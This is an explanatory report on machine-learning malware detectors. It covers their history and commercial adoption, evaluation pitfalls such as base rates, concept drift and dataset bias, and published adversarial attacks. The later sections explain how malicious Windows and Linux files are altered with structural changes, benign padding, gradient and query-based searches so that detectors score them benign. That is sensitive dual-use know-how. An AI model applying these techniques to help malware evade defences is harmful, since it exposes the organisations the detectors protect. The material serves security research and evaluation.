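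Verizon also compared files byte for byte, so two copies of one program packed differently counted as two unique samples. Palo Alto Networks' *Getting a Handle on the Scale of Modern Malware* (2013) examined more than 26,000 samples that several antivirus products had all missed, and found that over 40% were related once an analyst looked at the payload. A pattern signature for the shared code might have caught many of those, unless packing hid it.

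Hash lists do much worse. The security company Stairwell took 10,262 hashes from 769 threat reports published between 2023 and mid-2025 and found 16,104 more variants of the same malware. A company that blocked only the published hashes would have stopped about 39% of the combined total. Stairwell sells a way of finding such variants, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

There are also far more malicious files than people can inspect. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) gives an average of 500,000 a day, 7% more than in 2024. Even at ten minutes per file, checking them all would take more than 10,000 analysts working eight-hour days. Automatically grouping similar files reduces the work, but that is already a step towards letting software decide.

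### The research came before the money

In 1987 Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, published a model of intrusion detection that many later systems followed. Such a system looks for departures from a statistical profile of each user, including login times and the commands they run. Denning was concerned with break-ins and insiders who abused their access. The US Navy helped fund the work.

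Virus researchers turned to machine learning because they were short of time. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1995), in *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses*, wrote that human experts could barely keep pace with the "more than three" new viruses that appeared each day. Their employer, IBM, soon included a neural network in the antivirus software it shipped to millions of customers. According to *Neural networks for computer virus recognition*, the network looked only for boot-sector viruses, which infect the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. These made up about 5% of known viruses but caused nearly 90% of incidents. The developers had few samples to train on, and the network had to run within the memory and speed limits of a 1990s PC.

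*Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (Schultz, Eskin and colleagues, 2001) reports that IBM's neural network caught 80% to 85% of unknown boot-sector viruses with a false positive rate below 1%, but that IBM could not extend the method to other malware. To detect other malware as well, Schultz and colleagues collected 3,265 malicious and 1,001 benign programs and trained several models on the Windows functions each program used, its readable text and its byte sequences. Their best model detected 97.76% of malicious programs it had not seen in training, more than twice as many as a signature method.

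That comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage. Every commercial scanner already had signatures for the malware in the collection, so Schultz and colleagues had to write their own signature generator to test the model against. They also split the collection without regard to date, so a "new" program just meant one that was not in the training set. Still, the main ideas behind EMBER's features were in place by 2001. Schultz and colleagues reported that eight to ten malicious programs appeared each day at the time. Viruses made up 95% of the malware in their collection, and few virus writers then earned anything from their work.

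Products sold as AI antivirus appeared about a decade later. SentinelOne dates its founding to 2013 and says it started from the premise that AI could transform security. Cylance, which BlackBerry later bought, sold antivirus software built around a learned model. Ransomware is very unlikely to have prompted the founding of either company, because CryptoLocker, which showed how profitable ransoms in bitcoin could be, appeared only in September 2013.

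Ransomware helped to sell machine-learning products, and so did contempt for the older products. BlackBerry's *AV Declared Loser in Malware Wars* (2015) used Verizon's figures to argue for defences beyond "signatures of any kind". The same post quotes Verizon's warning that a file nobody has seen before is not necessarily an advanced or targeted attack, which fits the evidence on repacking.

By then vendors also had the data and servers that IBM had lacked. Stewart's talk lists signals from hundreds of millions of Windows customers, eight billion downloads and 400 billion emails. Vendors could use these resources to train models too large for a customer's PC.

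### What vendors reveal about their models

Microsoft has published the most detail. Its *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes how a new version of Emotet, a program that stole banking details, reached its first target, in North Carolina, at 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018. Over the next half hour, the attackers tried to infect more than a thousand computers. A model on the customers' computers, made up of 20 boosted trees, flagged the file based on the sequence of processor instructions recorded while an emulator ran it. Each computer then sent a description of the file to Microsoft's servers, where at least nine models classified the file as malicious, and the antivirus software blocked it.

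About 30 models ran in parallel on Microsoft's servers, some using millions of features, and the company updated most of them daily. Microsoft said it kept them there for security as well as for the computing power they need. Attackers can test models that run on their own computers as much as they like without Microsoft knowing, but to test the server models they have to contact Microsoft's servers, where the company can watch and react.

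Learned models are only part of these products. Microsoft's current documentation also describes rules written by experts. The component that monitors programs on the computer follows predetermined rules, and when it detects a suspicious sequence of actions, learned models on the servers analyze that sequence. SentinelOne says that some of the five engines in its software for cloud servers use AI and the others use rules.

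CrowdStrike (2022), which sells EDR software, says it tests each new model for false alarms before releasing it. Its software turns files on customers' computers into long lists of numbers and sends those lists to the company, which can then assess even files that customers will not share. CrowdStrike runs the new model on the stored lists for widely used files and looks for legitimate programs that the model would wrongly block. The company was adding about 86 million new file hashes a day to its collection, including those of benign files.

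Google's best-documented model identifies file types for Gmail. Nasr and colleagues quote Google's statement that the model allowed it to send 11% more files to its specialised AI scanners for malicious documents. Google has not published those scanners.

Vendors generally don't disclose their training data, current thresholds or the exact order of their detectors. Independent laboratories test the products, but the published results cover detection and false alarms, not how much computing power the products use or how well they resist evasion.

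We also do not know how many attacks the learned models stop that signatures and hand-written rules would have missed, which is the most useful figure for judging adoption. Microsoft has released a similar figure for one of its monotone models, whose malice scores cannot fall when features are added. On average, that model blocked malware that all of Microsoft's other detectors missed on 200,000 devices a month. Those other detectors include learned models, so the figure does not show what learning as a whole contributes.

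### What insurers and governments asked for

Ransomware's clearest effect on demand came through insurance. Ransomware was involved in 75% of cyber insurance claims in the first half of 2021, according to Tanium's *Ransomware is battering the cyber insurance industry*, and insurers responded with much stricter terms. *Cyber Insurance and Your IT Environment*, a guide from the advisory firm JMCO, lists five requirements that now appear on nearly every application, including EDR, or an outside service that does the same job, on every computer and server, with monitoring around the clock. Protecting only some machines does not count, because insurers paid for many losses that began on an unprotected machine. Sophos, which sells EDR, says that some insurers will not offer a policy without such controls.

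Independent researchers are more cautious about the effect. A 2023 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found growing evidence that insurance raises minimum security standards, particularly among smaller companies (SC Magazine, *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom*, 2023). Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* that insurance can at best help those able to get it. SecurityWeek objected that companies already have good reasons to protect themselves, since an attack threatens their profits and survival. On this view, ransomware still creates demand for protection, but insurers matter less.

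Espionage did more than cybercrime to bring about the US government's requirement that civilian federal agencies deploy endpoint detection and response (EDR). President Biden issued the executive order on 12 May 2021, five days after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline to the East Coast. The attack made the order more urgent, but officials had been preparing it for months, following the discovery of the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian intelligence hid malware in updates to widely used network software.

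An EDR product could meet both requirements with hand-written rules instead of machine learning. But the leading products include learned models, so companies that bought EDR to satisfy an insurer got the models too.

### How much of the adoption cybercrime explains

The volume of malware, regardless of who was writing it, and a shortage of analysts would have pushed vendors towards automation. IBM's researchers were struggling with a few viruses a day. CrowdStrike says most organisations are short of skilled staff, and that false alarms make the shortage worse because someone has to investigate them. Kaspersky's sales of managed detection, a service in which its own staff watch customers' systems, rose by 90% in 2025. Zawya's *Kaspersky reports 2025 financial results, driving revenue to $836 mln* attributes the demand to understaffing. This is good evidence of a shortage, although customers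 were partly paying for Kaspersky's analysts rather than for automation. Vendors have also tried to automate the analysts' work. Microsoft's Project Ire, for example, uses language models to investigate suspicious files.

However, the rise in volume, from a few new viruses a day to half a million malicious files, came largely from criminals who make money from infections and can generate variants automatically. (The two counts are not strictly comparable, since many of today's files are variants of the same program.) Kaspersky's detections of password stealers, which supply the cheap logins that ransomware affiliates buy, grew by 59% in 2025. Microsoft's *Machine learning vs social engineering* (2018) lists ransomware, banking Trojans and programs that mine cryptocurrency as outbreaks the company's models had recently stopped, and all three exist to make money.

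Cybercrime therefore had little to do with the invention of learned detectors, but it is probably the main reason vendors now use them so widely. Ransomware alone mattered less, because vendors already needed to recognise millions of variants of other criminal software and would probably have adopted learned models anyway. It mainly brought endpoint detection and response (EDR) to organisations that would otherwise have bought it later or not at all. Any more precise estimate is unreliable, because nearly every vendor advertises machine learning and almost none shows how much its product depends on it.

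### Whether faster intrusions strengthen the case

Many intrusions were already fast before the AI-assisted cases of 2026. According to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского»: в 2025 году свыше половины кибератак длились менее суток* (2026), 51% of the attacks that Kaspersky's incident responders handled in 2025 lasted less than a day, and these usually ended in encrypted files. Another third lasted 108 days on average, long enough for a person to notice something. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too late to stop many of the short attacks. Defenders have even less time when an intruder's AI model corrects a failed command within a minute.

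This is a strong argument for software that acts without waiting for a person, but a weaker one for learned detectors in particular, because hand-written rules work just as quickly. A learned detector has the advantage that it may recognise something unfamiliar, but the investigators of JadePuffer and the 3AM intrusion found familiar techniques carried out faster, so rules for those techniques would still apply. Learning becomes more valuable if AI also helps criminals produce new variants of their tools faster than experts can write rules, as the criminal with the automated testing laboratory was trying to do.

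The larger models must run faster to be useful here. In November 2025, Microsoft described work with the chipmaker NVIDIA to run transformer-based detectors quickly enough to block attacks as they happen. The companies presented it as a defence against AI-driven attacks, in which the attacking and defending models are trained together.

Mistakes also do more harm when software acts automatically. CrowdStrike warns that wrongly flagging a clean file can set off a response that takes down services and distracts analysts from real attacks. Wrongly cutting one laptop off from the network for an hour is tolerable, but doing the same to a hospital's patient records may not be. How much a company can safely leave to the software therefore depends on the software's false positive rate as well as its speed.

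## How accurate are the detectors when nobody is trying to fool them?

In laboratory tests, learned detectors often catch more than 95% of malware. The share of their alarms that are real may be lower than that if malware is rare among the files checked. They may also catch less of next year's malware if the test files don't closely resemble the ones customers will receive.

### Why most alarms can be false

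Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. With a detection rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 960 of the malicious files and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, analysts would spend more than 1,600 hours on the false ones.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of files that are malicious (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

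precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

In this example, finding all 1,000 malicious files would raise precision only from 8.8% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and raise precision to about 91%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that, under reasonable assumptions, false alarms are the main limit on their performance. In the later journal version, he added that the false alarm rate needed may in some cases be too low to achieve.

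The same detector's alarms are much more reliable where malware is common. If 10% of the files are malicious, 91% of its alarms are real even with a false positive rate of 1%. If half are, as in many research datasets, the figure is 99%. Precision measured on such a dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision at a company where nearly every file is harmless. The real proportion of malware is also hard to establish. Estimates for Android apps range from about 6% to almost 19%, and there is no reliable figure for Windows programs.

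### Training on the future

Researchers can easily hide concept drift by accident. They commonly test a model with cross-validation: they divide their data at random into, for example, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts members of nearly every family into the training data, including some that appeared after the test files and that a detector in real use could not have trained on.

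Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They rebuilt DREBIN, a well-known detector that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and scored it by F1, which combines precision P and detection rate D:

F1 = 2PD / (P + D).

DREBIN scored 0.91 in cross-validation, but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. A second detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

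An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide the problem completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the correct time order but made 90% of both the training and test apps malicious, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. The test contained so few benign apps that the detectors had little chance to raise false alarms.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test. All the training files must be older than the test files. The benign and malicious files must come from the same period, because otherwise a model can succeed by telling old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use. They noted that many published evaluations broke these rules, including some of their own.

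The group later corrected a finding in the first version of *TESSERACT*, which had suggested that a deep neural network stayed accurate for longer than simpler models. For the extended version, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps covering five years. Over the first two years of testing, the network was slightly ahead of DREBIN, with an average F1 of 0.64 against 0.61. Over all four years, the two were practically level, at 0.49 and 0.50.

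Kan and colleagues also found less drift outside Android. A boosted-tree model trained on three months of Windows programs from the EMBER data averaged an F1 of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its score dropped at the start of 2018, but EMBER's creators had chosen harder malware for that year's data, so drift may not account for the whole drop. The score of a detector for malicious PDF files barely declined, though that test covered only ten weeks.

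Drift occurs partly because software keeps acquiring new names and components. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) report that 85% of the distinct feature strings in their Android test period never occurred in the training year. Many of the new strings must be rare, so the change is smaller than it sounds. A fixed list of 10,000 strings covered 28% of a typical app's strings in the training year and 27% afterwards.

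Retraining is the usual remedy, but it requires a steady supply of correctly labelled new files and gives criminals regular opportunities to slip corrupted data into the training set.

### Detectors that learn the wrong thing

A model can succeed for the wrong reason even when its data is in the right order. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper contained at least three. The most common was unrepresentative data, which was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. In 73%, the model had benefited to some degree from information it would not have in practice. All 49 researchers who answered a follow-up survey agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one of the mistakes.

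One of their experiments shows how a detector can learn the wrong thing. They trained DREBIN on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it caught only 84.6%. The address of Google Play had been one of the five strongest signs of a benign app, so the model was partly learning where apps came from. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because there were ten benign apps for every malicious one. Calling every app benign would have been 91% accurate.

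Following the *TESSERACT* rules does not prevent this. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets that both obeyed the rules and covered the same years, and all five detectors they tested did better on the same one. Scores depended heavily on where the apps came from. When trained on Google Play apps, a recent detector called HCC had an F1 of 0.81 on Google Play apps and 0.26 on apps from other stores. When its benign and malicious training apps came from different sources, it scored 0.94 on test apps chosen the same way and 0.08 on test apps with the sources swapped.

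Chow and colleagues also found that which detector looks best can depend on the test year, so a good result from a single split may be due to luck, even when the training data predates the test data. On one dataset, MalScan averaged 0.42 when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. In the second case it beat both DREBIN and HCC, which had beaten it in the three earlier pairs of years.

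Labels are also a problem. Like EMBER, Android datasets usually take their labels from antivirus products and leave out the doubtful cases. Chow and colleagues calculated that requiring four products to flag an app before labelling it malware, as *TESSERACT* did, discards more than 56% of the apps flagged by at least one product in a major Android collection. They recommend requiring only two. Of the Android datasets they surveyed, 95% broke three or more of their recommendations.

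Windows benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) found that a few dominant features bias results on several datasets, including EMBER, and that academic benchmarks often overvalue complex models. They recommend simple models for comparison, including one that uses only a single feature.

### The same detector on other people's files

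A more demanding test is to train a detector on one collection and try it on others. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues did this in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026). They combined EMBER with BODMAS, a set of about 134,000 Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, and reduced the 2,381 features to as few as 128. They trained two copies of each of four kinds of tree model, each copy on half of the data, and took a weighted average of the two copies' scores, with weights chosen on separate validation files. The best pair on their own test data used boosted trees and 384 features.

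| Test files | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS, held back from training | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM: malware found in use in 2022 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO: malware made with attack-testing tools | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M: a large general collection | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS: heavily disguised programs from 2022 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This pattern probably comes from differences in how the collections were assembled or processed, and customers differ from one another in similar ways. Drift cannot explain it, because the detector did well on TRITIUM, which is newer than all the training data, and badly on SOREL-20M, which is mostly older than BODMAS. The SOREL-20M files are not unusually difficult either, since models trained on that collection detect more than 90% of its malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

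The ERMDS result is easier to understand, because its programs were obfuscated, for instance by packing, and the training data contained few such files. Adding ERMDS to the training data did not solve the problem, because detection on SOREL-20M then fell to 6%. These figures also overstate how well the detector would work in practice. They use the threshold that would give a false positive rate of exactly 1% on each collection, but a vendor has to choose the threshold before seeing a customer's files.

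On ERMDS the detector still had an F1 of 84%, but its AUC was only 55%. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one, so random guessing would get 50%. One of the two classes in ERMDS makes up 72% of the files. If that class is the malware, a program that flagged every file would also have an F1 of about 84%.

EMBER2024 avoids several of these problems. Joyce and colleagues collected 3.2 million files in six formats, trained on the first 52 weeks and tested on the next 12. They gave antivirus products time to catch up before labelling each file, and removed near-duplicates within each week. An untuned boosted-tree model detected 94.48% of the malicious test files at a false positive rate of 1%, so its performance fell little over three months. But half of the test files were malicious. In the example of a million files with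 0.1% malware, fewer than 9% of this model's alarms would be real.

The average also includes two groups of files that are harder to detect. The first contains 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from the training data. These are difficult because, as Rullo (2026) explains in *Phantomware*, a model learns a stable pattern from a family with many known samples but has little to learn from when a campaign has just begun. The second contains 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, missed at first.

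Joyce and colleagues mixed each group with the 303,000 benign test files and measured average precision across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the files that the products had missed, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test. The base-rate effect explains part of both drops, since malware made up only about 1% of the mixture with new families and 2% of the mixture with missed files. But it cannot explain why the model did worse on the missed files, which made up the larger share. The model seems to have moderate trouble with new families and much more with files that have already got past every antivirus scanner.

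Those 6,315 files are some of the best public evidence about commercial products, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate because Joyce and colleagues chose them for having been missed. VirusTotal also generally runs only the vendors' scanners, so a complete product might have stopped some of the files when they ran.

### Why anomaly detection suits networks badly

Intrusion detection systems that look for departures from normal traffic face a severe form of the base-rate problem, because a network produces enormous numbers of harmless events. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is poorly suited to this use, partly because it works best at recognising things similar to known examples. An anomaly detector learns only what normal traffic looks like and has to recognise attacks by how they differ from it.

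Several other difficulties make this worse. Normal traffic is so varied that harmless oddities are common. Errors also do more harm than they do in film recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be ruinous. An alarm shows only that something is unusual, so the analyst must still work out whether it is an attack, a problem that Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. Attackers can also adapt, and researchers have little realistic public data to test on because network traffic contains private information.

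They advised narrowing the task. Stanford lecture slides that draw on their paper recommend reducing the system's scope, favoring classification over searching for outliers, and giving analysts extra information with each alert. The slides also suggest using machine learning to find which features matter, then building an ordinary detector from them.

Malware detection has largely followed their advice. The models in the earlier sections learn to classify files or behaviour from labelled examples, both malicious and harmless, and vendors now have millions of these. This answers the objection about learning from one class, but only where good labels exist, and labelled attacks on a particular company's network are still scarce.

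Testing remains a weak point. Arp and colleagues examined Kitsune, an anomaly detector that computes 115 features for every packet of network traffic and feeds them to a set of neural networks trained on normal traffic. One of its test recordings covers 119 minutes on a small network, during which malware called Mirai spreads among connected devices. As a comparison, they simply counted packets in ten-second windows. If Q₁ and Q₃ are the counts that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the normal windows, their method raises an alarm whenever a count falls outside the range

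Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁).

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the packet count detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%. The attack in the recording produced so much traffic that almost any method would have detected it, and the harmless traffic seemed to stop when it began. Kitsune may still be better at detecting attacks that produce less traffic, but this recording can't be used to test that. Ten years after Sommer and Paxson, Arp and colleagues were still urging researchers to test outside such closed settings.

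### What product tests measure

Buyers can also consult independent tests of complete products, which avoid some of the problems with laboratory tests. AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria expose security products to recent malware, including malicious web pages, and check whether the computer ends up infected. They also count how often each product blocks legitimate software. Every layer of the product can contribute, as it would for a customer, so the results are a fair guide to the whole product but do not measure its learned detector separately.

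Most well-known products score close to the maximum, and small differences between them mean little. If a product stops all of 400 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that a product's false positive rate is below 0.01%, the level that made most alarms real in the example, a laboratory would need to test about 30,000 benign files without a single false positive.

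MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, tests EDR products by re-enacting the documented methods of known attackers step by step and recording which steps each product detects or blocks. The 2024 round included behaviour typical of the ransomware operations LockBit and Cl0p, and counted false alarms for the first time. MITRE does not rank the products. Vendors know beforehand which kind of adversary to expect, and can change their settings during the evaluation and try again, so the results show what a product can detect when experts configure it.

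As far as their published methods show, none of these tests includes an attacker who adapts to the product. AV-Comparatives comes closest, with a separate test in which its staff build targeted attacks that use evasion techniques. But they prepare a set of attacks and run it against the products, whereas a criminal can buy one product and keep changing a file until it gets through. A high score is therefore almost no evidence about C, the cost of evasion.

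## How can a malicious file be changed so that a model calls it benign?

Much of a file has no effect on what the program does, so an attacker can change what a static model measures without changing the harmful part. Researchers have done this to single models since at least 2018, with success rates from 10% to 100%. The rates depend as much on the model and the test method as on the quality of the attack.

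### Why a program is harder to alter than a picture

When a model classifies pictures, an attacker can change its input directly. He calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's score, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that moves the score toward the result he wants. The result is still a valid picture as long as each value stays between 0 and 255.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model receives, from the problem space, which contains the actual files. Turning a file into its list of numbers is easy, but there is usually no way to turn a list back into a file. For example, an attacker might work out that a tree model would pass his file if one of its import slots held a different value. But the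 hashing trick puts many function names into each slot, and no formula turns the desired list of numbers into a working program. He has to alter the file, recompute the features and check the result.

An attacker who alters a file usually changes some features by accident too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Adding a section to hold some harmless text also changes the file's size, its number of sections and its byte counts, and those changes may make the model more likely to call the file malicious. This happened in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, where the EMBER tree model missed 3,001 malicious files in their original form but detected them after they were altered. One tool, aimed at a different model, produced nearly all of these altered files.

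Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing an attack on real files should specify:

- which changes the attacker can make
- what behaviour must survive them, and how to test that it has
- whether the altered file would look plausible to a person inspecting it
- whether the changes would survive simple processing before the file reaches the model

Defenders could undo some published attacks. One attack on Android detectors only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Pierazzi and colleagues note that a defender could undo this by looking for permissions the app never uses. Their own attack moved working code from one app into another, and evaded both the Android detector DREBIN and a hardened version of DREBIN. Altering an app took a few minutes on average.

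### Changes that leave the program working

Let S(x) be the set of changes to program x that don't alter what it does. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition as Sem(x) = Sem(x′), where x′ is the changed program and Sem(x) is what x does.

*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) sorts the changes an attacker can make to a malicious file into two kinds. Structural changes use the leeway in the file format without altering the code that runs. An attacker can overwrite header fields that Windows ignores, fill the gaps between sections, add bytes after the end of the file, insert a new section, or list an imported function that the program never calls. Behavioural changes alter the code itself but are meant to preserve the program's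 outcome, for example by replacing an instruction with an equivalent one or by packing the program.

Structural changes are less likely to break the program, but they only work against static models. Attaching a megabyte of unused text to a program doesn't change how it behaves in a sandbox.

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so in general nobody can prove that a change belongs to S(x). Pierazzi and colleagues instead treat two programs as equivalent if they give the same results on an agreed set of tests. Demetrio and colleagues rely on the file format. If Windows never executes the added content, the program should work as before, so the attacker can skip the slow step of running every version in a sandbox.

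### The attacker's problem, with a toy model

The attacker wants a low score, but he may also want to keep the file small, because a much simpler check could flag a file that is oddly large or has too many sections. Demetrio and colleagues combine the two aims. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses a change t from S(x) to minimise

f(t(x)) + λ·c(t),

where f is the model's malice score, c(t) is the number of bytes added, and λ sets how much he cares about size. A further limit, T, caps the number of times he may query the model.

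An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model adds up a weight for every feature it finds in a file. The total z is the log-odds that the file is malicious, and the score is p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A ransomware file has z = 3, so its score is 0.95. The model has also learned that certain harmless features, such as pieces of text common in ordinary software, are each worth −0.5. The attacker adds eight of them:

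z = 3 − 8 × 0.5 = −1, so p = 0.27.

The program still encrypts the victim's files exactly as before.

The number of additions the attacker needs depends on the threshold. If the product blocks only files that score above 0.9, two are enough. With a threshold of 0.5, he needs seven. He needs fourteen to score below 0.02, so that a two-threshold pipeline clears the file without running the emulator. The high thresholds that protect legitimate programs therefore make evasion easier. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes such cautious thresholds as an opening for attackers.

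The best number of additions depends on the size penalty. If the penalty is 0.05 per addition, the total of score and penalty is lowest at ten additions, where the score is 0.12 and the penalty is 0.50. If it is 0.10 per addition, the attacker does best to leave the file alone. Even with the smaller penalty, the first addition raises the total from 0.95 to 0.97, and the total doesn't drop below 0.95 until the fourth. A search that accepted only immediate improvements would stop at once, so practical attacks usually try several combinations in parallel.

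Real models are more complicated than the example. In a set of decision trees, the effect of one feature depends on the others, and every addition has side effects. If each harmless feature in the example also had a side effect worth +0.2, getting below 0.5 would take eleven additions instead of seven.

### The shortcuts that models learn

A detector can rely on features that have nothing to do with harm, as DREBIN did with the address of Google Play. Anderson and colleagues say that attackers look for features that are associated with benign software but don't make it benign. For example, a malicious program can contain the same text as a word processor.

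MalConv is especially vulnerable to added content because it keeps only each filter's strongest response. Added content can raise these responses but never lower them, so the malicious fragment still counts as much as before. But if the network has learned to count some filters' responses as evidence that a file is benign, added benign text will raise those responses and lower the malware score.

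Models that use EMBER features have a different weakness, because some of those features are proportions. If an attacker adds 1,200 KB from benign programs to a 300 KB file, the original bytes make up only a fifth of the byte counts.

Packing a malicious file does not always help the attacker. Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs with a common packer. Both models they tested gave the benign programs higher scores once packed, while the scores of the malicious ones barely changed. They suspect that the training data contained many packed malicious files and few packed benign ones. But in experiments by Anderson and colleagues, packing with the same packer was the most successful single change for three of four groups of malware. For the fourth, ransomware, the most successful change was renaming sections, whose names are largely arbitrary. The two teams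 attacked models trained on different data, and a change that works against one model may fail against another.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with full knowledge of a neural network can calculate its gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each input. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) applied this to MalConv by adding bytes at the end of malicious files. Bytes cannot change by small amounts, so the method uses the network's first step, which replaces each byte with eight learned numbers. It calculates the direction in which those numbers should move, then picks the byte whose numbers lie closest to that direction. It goes through the added bytes one at a time and repeats the process up to 20 times.

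In one experiment, a network was trained on half of a collection of 13,195 programs, and 200 malicious files from the other half were altered. With 10,000 added bytes, about 1% of the network's input, 60% of the files evaded detection. Random bytes had little effect. In one example, the successful additions consisted of a few repeated byte values.

The 60% is hard to generalise. The network had far less training data than the original MalConv and read only the first million bytes of a file instead of two million, and Kolosnjaji and colleagues acknowledge that both may have helped the attack. The network also missed about 15% of unaltered malicious files, which may account for some of the successes. On the other hand, the researchers attacked the least sensitive part of the file. The gradient was much larger near the beginning, where changes are harder to make safely.

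Gradients don't help an attacker against decision trees, because a tree's score stays flat and then jumps when a feature crosses a threshold. The attacker has to query the model or find a substitute model.

### Querying the model

Anderson and colleagues simulated an attacker that could see only whether the model classified a file as malicious or benign, and could make up to ten changes to each file. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when one succeeds, and gradually learns which to prefer. The target model was a set of boosted trees trained on 100,000 files, with a false positive rate of about 1% and a detection rate of about 90%.

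In tests on files it had not been trained on, the attacking program evaded the model with 24% of general malware, 19% of one kind of adware, 12% of ransomware and 10% of a family of viruses. Choosing changes at random did almost as well, with 23%, 18%, 9% and 9%. Nearly all the success therefore came from the available changes, and little came from learning which ones to choose.

Demetrio and colleagues did much better with GAMMA, mainly because they stopped inserting random material. GAMMA takes pieces of data from benign programs and searches for the best mixture with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution:

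1. It creates a group of candidate mixtures, each specifying how much of every benign piece to insert.
2. It builds the altered files, queries the model and rates each candidate by its score plus the size penalty.
3. It keeps the best candidates, combines pairs of them and makes a few random alterations.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the queries run out or the results stop improving.

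The test used 500 malicious files and about 500 queries per file. The table shows what the two models still detected when GAMMA inserted the benign material as new sections.

| Size penalty | Trees: still detected | Trees: average added | MalConv: still detected | MalConv: average added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |
| Medium | 22% | 643 KB | 10% | 487 KB |
| Strong | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |

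Before the attack, the trees detected 95% of the malware in the larger collection from which these files came, and MalConv detected 69%. MalConv's 4% looks worse than it is, because MalConv probably missed nearly a third of these files before they were altered.

Hiding the score from the attacker made little difference. When GAMMA received only the verdict, the tree model detected 31% of the files after 30 queries and 21% after about 500, although the files grew larger. Each query to the tree model took about 0.6 seconds, so 500 took about five minutes.

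*Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware* compares five attacks and also finds a link between how effective an attack is and how much it changes the file. GAMMA was the most effective and changed the files most, while the two least effective attacks changed them least.

An attack developed against one model works less often against another. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset* cites a tool that was trained to evade the EMBER tree model. It succeeded with 54% of files against that model and 11% against MalConv.

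### Which changes work on Linux programs

Most of this research concerns Windows, but many servers run Linux, whose programs use a different file format. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) presents an attack with 12 kinds of change and seven sources of content. The attack tries many combinations on each file and continues with those that get the lowest malware scores.

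MalConv was trained on 882 programs, and the attack was tested on 160 malicious files, of which the network detected 155. The attack enabled 105 of those 155 files (67.74%) to evade detection. Repeating the test with one group of content sources at a time gave the clearest evidence of what the network had learned.

| Main content added | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Text from benign programs used in training | 67.7% |
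| Text from other benign programs | 67.1% |
| Manual pages for common Linux commands | 14.2% |
| Code from the same commands | 3.9% |
| Random bytes | 3.9% |

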